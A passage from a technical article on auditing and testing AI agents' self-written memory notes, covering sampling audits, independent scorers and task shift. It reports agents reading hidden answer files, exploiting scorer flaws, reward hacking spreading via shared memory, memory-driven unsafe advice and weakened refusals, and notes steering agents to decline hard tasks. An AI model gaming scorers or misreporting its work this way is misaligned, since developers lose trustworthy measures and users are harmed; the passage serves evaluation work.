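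After each session, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far the agent had applied each note. A model rated the same thing from the finished code, and its ratings matched those of two researchers on 97.5% of a 200-item sample. The average gap between perceived and actual use was 0.42 points with automatic memory, 0.38 with the text file and 0.19 with MemoSync. Participants overestimated use about as much as they underestimated it. "Actual use" means that the code was consistent with the note, so it includes cases where the agent would have written the same code without the note.

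Participants with the text file could read every note but were the least accurate about what the agent had stored, scoring 76.2%, compared with 87.1% for automatic memory and 93.6% for MemoSync. Zhang and colleagues also interviewed a developer whose memory file had grown past 2,000 lines, which made it almost impossible to review in full. A careful audit of a store that size has to start by choosing a sample.

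### Choosing which notes to check

Suppose auditors check 60 notes at random and find no faults. If a share p of the notes were faulty, the chance of this result would be about (1 − p)⁶⁰, which is 5% when p is 4.9%. The auditors can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 5% of the notes are faulty. This assumes that they recognize every fault. If they recognize only 80% of faults, the bound rises to about 6%.

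A low fault rate may not be enough, because a few notes can do most of the harm. If a store of 300 notes contains three harmful ones, the chance that a random sample of 60 misses all three is

(240/300) × (239/299) × (238/298) ≈ 0.51

A sample therefore has about an even chance of being clean. The auditors would need to check 189 notes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the three, and 295 to have the same chance of finding all three.

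Sampling by frequency of use is more efficient when the agent uses the harmful notes often. The auditors draw 60 retrievals at random from the log and check the note in each. If the three harmful notes account for 5% of retrievals, the chance of missing all of them falls to 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. This method estimates how often the agent reads a faulty note. To estimate the share of notes that are faulty, the auditors must give less weight to notes that were more likely to be drawn.

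With a playbook, the agent sees every note on every task, so frequency of use can't help auditors choose which notes to check first. They can start with the blocks that have the largest measured effects, positive or negative. A large negative effect suggests harmful advice, while a large positive one could come from a note about the scorer. Whoever chooses the notes should not tell the labellers the measured effects.

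Both methods can overlook a note that the agent rarely uses but that could do serious damage, such as advice to delete old exports when the disk is full. So it is worth checking every note that recommends an irreversible action and using part of the audit for a random sample. Choosing notes by support count would leave out even more, because 144 of the 191 guidelines in the store that DeepSeek-V3.2 built with IBM's system each came from a single lesson.

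### Audits compared with experiments

An audit can catch the advice to delete old exports before the agent follows it, whereas an experiment on live tasks might reveal the problem only after the files were gone. A safer experiment tests each lesson before storing it. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) does this with four groups of diagnostic cases. Two groups check whether the lesson captures a useful pattern, and the other two check whether it is too general or interferes with what the agent already does well. Keeping every lesson that improved the episode it came from was not enough for stable improvement over time.

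An audit can't show that a correct note is useful. Zhao and colleagues tested stores that contained only entries people had verified. In all five set-ups, these entries helped the agent complete some tasks it had originally failed, but in four of them, final success on held-out tasks was no better than with no notes. The verified entries were often tied to particular steps in the original task.

Plausible wording can also mislead an auditor. Jayaram and colleagues first asked a model to reduce its lessons to a small set of highly relevant rules, and they thought the twelve it produced read well. Those twelve raised DeepSeek-V3.2's success on AppWorld by 2.9 points, while the full set of 191 guidelines raised it by 9.5. The short list did more per rule, so its rules were not necessarily bad, but an auditor couldn't have told from reading them how much useful advice was missing. An auditor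 reading quickly might also have accepted the rule about always supplying an answer on AppWorld, as the agent that tagged it did.

Audits can explain problems that experiments detect. In the pagination case, a newly failed task revealed a problem, and a person then found the guideline's missing condition. A developer who had only the test result might have deleted the whole guideline, including its sound advice to read every page.

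## Separating useful knowledge from score inflation and steering

An auditor can easily flag a note that mentions the scorer, but a note like "Explain in the summary how you converted the dates" looks like ordinary good advice. Only someone who knows how the judge grades would see that it earns marks even when the total is wrong. An ablation can't distinguish it from a useful note, because removing either one lowers the score.

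### Content that raises a score without improving the work

| Kind of content | Invented example from the invoice agent | Where it can raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | "The March total for Harlow Ltd is 4,812.60." | Tasks that come up again |
| Knowledge of the scorer | "The checker looks only for the word DONE on the last line." | Every task with that checker |
| Changes in response style | "Sound certain, and describe the date conversion." | Tasks where the judge rewards that style |
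| Changes in the tasks | "Turn away exports longer than 500 rows." | Averages over the tasks the agent still attempts |

Notes that change the agent's style or its tasks are steering content, which shifts what the agent attempts or how it responds in later episodes, whether or not it helps. None of this content is always bad. A stored total is useful if a customer asks for it every month, and turning away work that the agent can't do may be sensible. It becomes a problem when a developer takes the higher score as evidence of better work.

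Stored answers are the easiest to recognize in the text, because they give a value instead of a way to find it. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a benchmark of what written skills add to an agent's work, scores predictions against outcomes that the agent never sees, so the agent can't store those answers. When an agent can see answers, the developer has to control what it keeps. *SkillRevise* (2026), a method for revising skills that a model wrote, requires a stored skill to describe how to discover or check a file path or value, and treats a saved fix for one repository as leakage. It also acknowledges that feedback from visible checks can still encourage overfitting to those checks.

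Finding answers in an agent's notes doesn't show that they raised its score. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a model read an agent's attempts at research questions and rewrote the agent's prompts. The prompts resemble a playbook because a model wrote them from past attempts, though they are not agent memory. Nearly half the words in the best version recorded answers to training questions, yet those answers did not raise the reward, even on the questions they came from. On 500 questions about topics that played no part in the rewriting, the best version raised the average reward from 0.702 to 0.781 (95% interval for the gain 0.051 to 0.107). A hand-written version of its general advice produced much of that gain.

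The gain on the 24 questions used to choose the best version was larger, at 0.202. Lumer and colleagues attribute the difference to choosing the best of several candidates on a small set with a noisy judge. A smaller gain on new tasks therefore doesn't by itself show that the notes contain answers.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a more direct sign. Agents reviewing commercial contracts found old result files containing the expected answers and passed all 47 test cases. Without access to files, the same skill passed 68.1%. The cheating came to light because the agents passed a case with a mistaken expected answer that no honest analysis would produce. Wahi now plants such cases deliberately. A developer could adapt this to notes by giving a few practice tasks wrong reference answers. If the agent later gives those answers only when it has its notes, it is probably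 copying them from the notes.

### Crossing the notes with the scorer

To separate useful knowledge from knowledge of the scorer, we can have the agent attempt each task with and without its notes, then have both the original scorer and an independent scorer grade every output. Here is an invented result.

| Scorer | Without notes | With notes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 84 | +14 |
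| Independent | 66 | 69 | +3 |

Only 3 of the 14 points carry over to the independent scorer, and the other 11 do not. If Vᴼ is the average score from the original scorer and Vᴵ the average from the independent one, the part that doesn't carry over is

[Vᴼ(S) − Vᴼ(∅)] − [Vᴵ(S) − Vᴵ(∅)] = 14 − 3 = 11

The notes can account for at most 11 points of inflation, not the full 15-point gap between the two scores with notes (84 and 69), because the original scorer already gave scores 4 points higher in the runs without notes.

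Grading the same outputs with two scorers shows where the scorers disagree, and it needs no further runs of the agent. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) graded code with one evaluator that had known weaknesses a program could exploit and a stricter one that blocked those exploits. They counted a submission as an exploit only if it passed the weak evaluator, failed the strict one and contained a known exploit. They needed the last condition because a strict evaluator can also fail a program for unrelated reasons. For notes, a person can likewise read the outputs that pass only the original scorer and check what went wrong.

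An experiment may detect score inflation with far fewer runs than it needs to tell whether the notes have any real value. Suppose that each arm has 200 independent runs. Without notes, 6% of outputs pass only the original scorer and 2% pass only the independent one. With notes, the figures are 16% and 1%. These numbers are consistent with the table. The gap between the scorers grows by 11 points, from 4 to 15, with a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the increase is clearly more than noise. The 3-point gain under the independent scorer has a standard error of about 4.7 points, so the true gain could be zero or negative. The inflation is easier to measure because the scorers agree on most outputs, which therefore add no noise to the difference between them.

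Both scorers must grade the same tasks. Lumer and colleagues also calculate a "gaming gap", which is the gain on the validation questions under the scorer used for optimization, minus the gain on held-out questions under a common scorer. The gap is a useful warning sign, but the two gains are measured on different questions and, in most set-ups, with different scorers, so a large gap could come from either difference.

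A developer who uses Randomized Block Curation could apply the same idea to find the notes responsible, by fitting the regression once to the original scores and once to the independent ones. A block that adds 10 points under the original scorer and nothing under the independent one is a good place to look for notes that inflate the score. Pham and colleagues did not design their method for this, but this use would only require grading the practice episodes a second time.

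### Choosing the independent scorer

An independent scorer should measure the same goal in a different way. For the invoice agent, it could compare totals with the ledger instead of grading the explanation. Fixed checks like this are easiest to trust when a task has a definite result, and none of the scorers in *SkillBuffBench* use a model's judgement.

For work that does need judgement, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of methods for getting web content cited in AI-generated answers, gives useful advice on model judges. The judge should come from a different model family than the system that produced the text. It should not know which condition each output came from, and it should see the versions in random order. Researchers should check each part of its judgement against a sample of human ratings, and keep at least one measure that involves no judge. The human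 sample should also be separate from any examples used to tune the judge. Wahi tuned a judge's instructions on 15 code directories until the judge gave the exact reference score 80% of the time, but it did so only 51.9% of the time over all 54 directories.

An imperfect scorer can make a real gain look like inflation. If the independent scorer wrongly passes a share f of failed tasks and wrongly fails a share m of successful ones, it multiplies any real gain by

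1 − f − m

With both error rates at 10%, a real gain of 14 points appears as 11.2, so a small difference between scorers is expected even when the whole gain is real. For random errors alone to reduce 14 points to 3, f and m would have to add up to almost 0.8, which would make the scorer nearly useless. This calculation assumes the notes don't change the error rates. If they lead the agent to write correct answers in a format that the independent scorer can't read, the scorer will understate their value.

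Score ceilings also distort the comparison. An agent that scores 98 out of 100 without notes under the independent scorer can gain at most 2 points there, however good the notes are. If the original scorer leaves more room, most of the gain will seem not to carry over. A ceiling under the original scorer can hide inflation, because a score that is already 98 can barely rise. The tasks should leave room for improvement under both scorers.

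The subtraction also makes no sense if the scorers use different scales. Fourteen points on a judge's 100-point scale may not correspond to fourteen more correct totals out of a hundred. One remedy is to convert both scores to pass or fail, with the thresholds fixed in advance. Another is to measure how much each score rises after an improvement known to be real, such as correcting some of the totals by hand. If those corrections add 10 points under the original scorer and 5 under the independent one, each independent point equals two original points. A gain of 3 under the independent scorer then corresponds to 6 original points, leaving 8 of the 14 unexplained instead of 11.

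The most serious difficulty is that the design can't detect a flaw both scorers share. In another of Wahi's cases, an error in processing human feedback led to a contract being labeled compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission and lost marks for it. The model revising the agent's instructions then deleted the rules about tax. A second judge using the same labels would also have scored the deletion as an improvement.

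Fixing some of a scorer's flaws may also shift exploitation to the others. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) studied models during reinforcement learning with a scorer that had three known kinds of flaw. When two were fixed, exploitation concentrated on the one that still earned reward. The experiment changed the models' weights and involved no notes, but if a developer selects notes for high scores, the store could similarly come to exploit whichever flaws remain. A gain that persists under an independent scorer may still come from flaws that both scorers share.

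Easy tests can miss score inflation too. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) found that most models exploited planted shortcuts more often as games became harder. In *SpecBench* (2026), a study of coding agents, the gap between measured score and real performance widened as agents received more steps. The comparison should therefore include tasks as hard and step budgets as large as those the agent will have in actual use.

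### Experiments on misleading memory

*Your Agent May Misevolve* contains the clearest comparison of behaviour with and without misleading memory. It uses 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each has a history of actions and feedback that makes some shortcut look successful, followed by a new request. In one medical case, the user had been shot, and an agent with such a history offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

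With the histories in their prompts, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose in more than 60% of cases actions that had earned good feedback but harmed the user or another party. Without the histories, none of the seven models did so. This comparison isolates the effect of stored content. But the researchers wrote the histories, so the result doesn't show how often agents would write such memories. The study also doesn't complete the notes-by-scorer design, because the judges assessed whether each response was unsafe, not what feedback it would have earned.

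In a longer run from the same study, an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B built up its memory over 100 rounds of simulated customer service, with ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. In the preceding rounds, it had received a high rating after refunding an unreasonable request, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. This shows how one rewarded episode can affect later ones, but the evidence comes from a single run, and the agent stored records of its interactions rather than written lessons.

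*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* repeated the 40-case test with 11 newer models. These averages give the percentage of unsafe responses and are calculated from the paper's results for each model.

| Domain | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48 | 81 |
| Customer service | 1 | 89 |
| Medicine | 0 | 64 |
| Finance | 1 | 32 |

The rise in unsafe responses in the sales domain is harder to interpret because most models already gave many without memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave none in any domain, with or without memory, so the same memory can have no measured effect on one model and a very large effect on another. The rates for each model move in steps of ten points, which suggests ten cases per domain. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged all the responses, so any bias it has could affect every row. The comparison isolates the effect of prepared histories well, but it doesn't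 measure how often agents write such histories.

The instructions given with a memory also affect how often agents respond unsafely. In the original study, telling agents to treat memories as references and make their own decisions reduced the average rate of unsafe responses from 71.8% to 51.4%. In the follow-up, a similar warning eliminated GPT-5.2's unsafe responses in sales but left the rate at 100% in customer service.

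Notes that an agent wrote itself can also have side effects. In a separate test in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on ordinary software tasks and distilled strategies from its attempts. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code without the strategies, but only 54.4% with them in its prompt. The model's weights did not change, so the added text must account for the difference. Without a control that used unrelated text of the same length, we can't tell how much of the drop came from the strategies' content. The result is an example of steering rather than score inflation, since the strategies may have been good advice for the software tasks.

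This kind of drift can happen even when feedback is accurate. In *TAME* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), agents started with empty memories and worked through harmless tasks in mathematics, science, coding and tool use. The only feedback they received was whether each answer was correct, and it was accurate. As their memories grew, task performance generally improved, while scores on separate tests of safety, truthfulness, privacy and similar qualities tended to fall, though not in every domain. Comparing an agent with its own empty-memory starting point isolates the effect of stored memory. But the two sets of scores come from different questions, so a fall in one doesn't mean that the gain in the other was false.

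Roth and colleagues studied what happens after a model's first exploit. Three models each played 20 series of ten Wordle games, with all earlier games still in their context. A hidden file held the answer, and the software recorded whenever a model read it. Models often played several games before reading the file, but after doing so once they almost always did it again. The retained context probably explains much of this, since it includes the file's location after the first read. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, because it compares games with and without an earlier exploit rather than retained context with cleared context. The models also kept a full record of play instead of writing notes. The experiment therefore shows a related mechanism but doesn't measure the effect of stored notes.

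One of Wahi's self-improvement loops gives the clearest example of a score rising without better work. A model rewrote the instructions of an agent that reviews documents, and a second model judged whether the agent's explanations matched those of human reviewers. The new instructions made the agent begin each explanation with set phrases full of the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of passing explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

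This resembles the notes-by-scorer design, but the text was a prompt, not stored notes. Precision also measures something different from explanation quality, since an agent could explain its findings better without finding more defects. Human ratings of the same explanations would have been a stronger check. The result comes from one author's field report, with single runs on small test sets. No test set is the right size to produce both percentages, so the two figures may not cover the same cases.

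Testing notes with a different reader model can't rule out that they contain knowledge about the scorer. Hu and colleagues gave ordinary coding agents ten programs that a reward-hacking model had written for other tasks. Confirmed exploits appeared in 84.9% of Claude Opus 4.7's submissions and 0.4% of GPT-5.5's. The agents received code examples rather than notes, but Hu and colleagues also report that exploits spread through shared memory. In a writer–reader grid, an exploit could therefore look like knowledge that transfers well when one model reads it and like worthless text when another does.

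Training can also change how a model responds to the same memory. *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models before and after training on self-generated tasks. The share of cases in which a model resisted misleading memory fell for five of the six models, most sharply from 61.0% to 34.1% for one based on Qwen3-8B. For two of the smaller coding models, one up and one down, the change was only about two cases each. The experiment changed the models' weights and not the notes, but it suggests that developers should retest an old store after training the model that reads it.

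### Notes that change the tasks

All of these comparisons assume that the notes don't influence which tasks the agent faces. This assumption can fail. An agent that chooses its own research questions may use its notes to pick easier ones. Customers may stop bringing work that the agent handles badly. Hu and colleagues found that when a coordinating model assigns tasks to several agents, it could favour those that exploit the scorer. An agent may also leave files that make its next task easier. These are examples of auto-induced distributional shift, which Krueger and colleagues study.

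Suppose the invoice agent's notes tell it to discourage long exports, and some customers take their long exports elsewhere. The notes also contain advice that helps with short exports but causes mistakes on long ones. The numbers are invented.

| Type of export | Share of tasks at first | Share of tasks later | Success without notes | Success with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60% | 90% | 90 | 95 |
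| Long | 40% | 10% | 40 | 20 |

The agent succeeds on 70% of tasks at first, without notes, and on 87.5% later, with notes. A developer who suspects that the tasks have become easier might run an ablation on the later tasks. The agent succeeds on 85% of those without the notes and 87.5% with them, so the notes seem to add 2.5 points. But on the original mix of tasks, which is the work customers wanted done, the notes lower success by 5 points, from 70% to 65%.

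The ablation correctly measures the notes' value on the later tasks, but the notes helped to determine what those tasks were. If D₀ is the original set of tasks and D₁ the later set, the observed rise splits into

V(S; D₁) − V(∅; D₀) = [V(S; D₁) − V(∅; D₁)] + [V(∅; D₁) − V(∅; D₀)]

In the example, the two brackets are 2.5 and 15, which add up to 17.5. An ablation on the later tasks measures only the first. The notes' value on the original tasks, V(S; D₀) − V(∅; D₀), is −5, and neither bracket measures it.

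To solve this problem, the test tasks have to come from a source that the notes can't influence. An independent scorer wouldn't solve it, because it would be grading the same altered set of tasks. The simplest method is to choose the tasks before the agent writes its first note and start each run from a clean copy of the environment. If those tasks become outdated, the developer can draw new ones from customers who have dealt only with an agent without notes.

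The agent can also change a task after receiving it, for example by totalling only the rows that are easy to read, so the scorer should grade the result against the original request, not the agent's restatement of it. Tasks that the agent declines should stay in the average, and should normally count as failures unless declining was the right response. If they are left out, a note that leads the agent to decline difficult tasks will raise its success rate. It also helps to record how often the agent declines, asks a question or narrows the request in each arm, because Tan and colleagues found that notes can increase caution without improving decisions.

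Testing the agent on a fixed set of tasks measures how the notes affect its performance, but not how they affect which tasks customers bring. To measure both, a developer could randomly assign each customer to an agent with notes or one without, keep them in that group for the whole experiment, and include work they took elsewhere in the analysis. Randomizing individual requests would not work, because a customer's experience with the notes could affect a later request handled without them.

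### What each test should show

Two kinds of content can produce the same result on one test and different results on another, so no single test can tell all five kinds apart. The table leaves out paraphrasing because a faithful rewrite preserves all five. Most real stores contain a mixture, so their results will be less clear-cut than these predictions.

A dagger (†) marks a prediction that rests on reasoning alone. The other predictions have some experimental support, although part of it comes from experiments on prompts, worked examples or code rather than stored notes.

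| Test | Transferable knowledge | Local facts | Stored answers | Scorer knowledge | Steering content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the notes | Score falls | Score falls where the fact applies | Score usually falls on repeated tasks | Score falls | Score may rise or fall |
| Change the reader | Gain if the reader can use the advice | Gain if the reader needs the same fact | Gain on repeated tasks | Some readers adopt the exploit | Many readers shift in the same direction |
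| Use new tasks of the same kind | Gain remains, perhaps smaller | Gain remains while the fact holds† | No gain, or a loss | Gain remains with the same scorer† | Shift often remains |
| Change the domain or environment | Smaller gain | No gain, or a loss† | No gain, or a loss | Gain only if the scorer has the same flaw† | Shift can remain |
| Use an independent scorer | Similar gain | Similar gain† | Similar gain on repeated tasks† | Little or no gain | Harm may appear that the original score missed |
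| Draw tasks independently of the notes | Gain remains | Gain depends on how often the fact applies† | Gain only on tasks that repeat† | Gain remains with the same scorer† | Any gain from easier tasks disappears† |
| Have people audit the notes | Notes look correct, but may not be useful | Notes are true, but may lack a condition | Specific answers are visible | Notes may look like ordinary advice† | Each note may look harmless by itself† |
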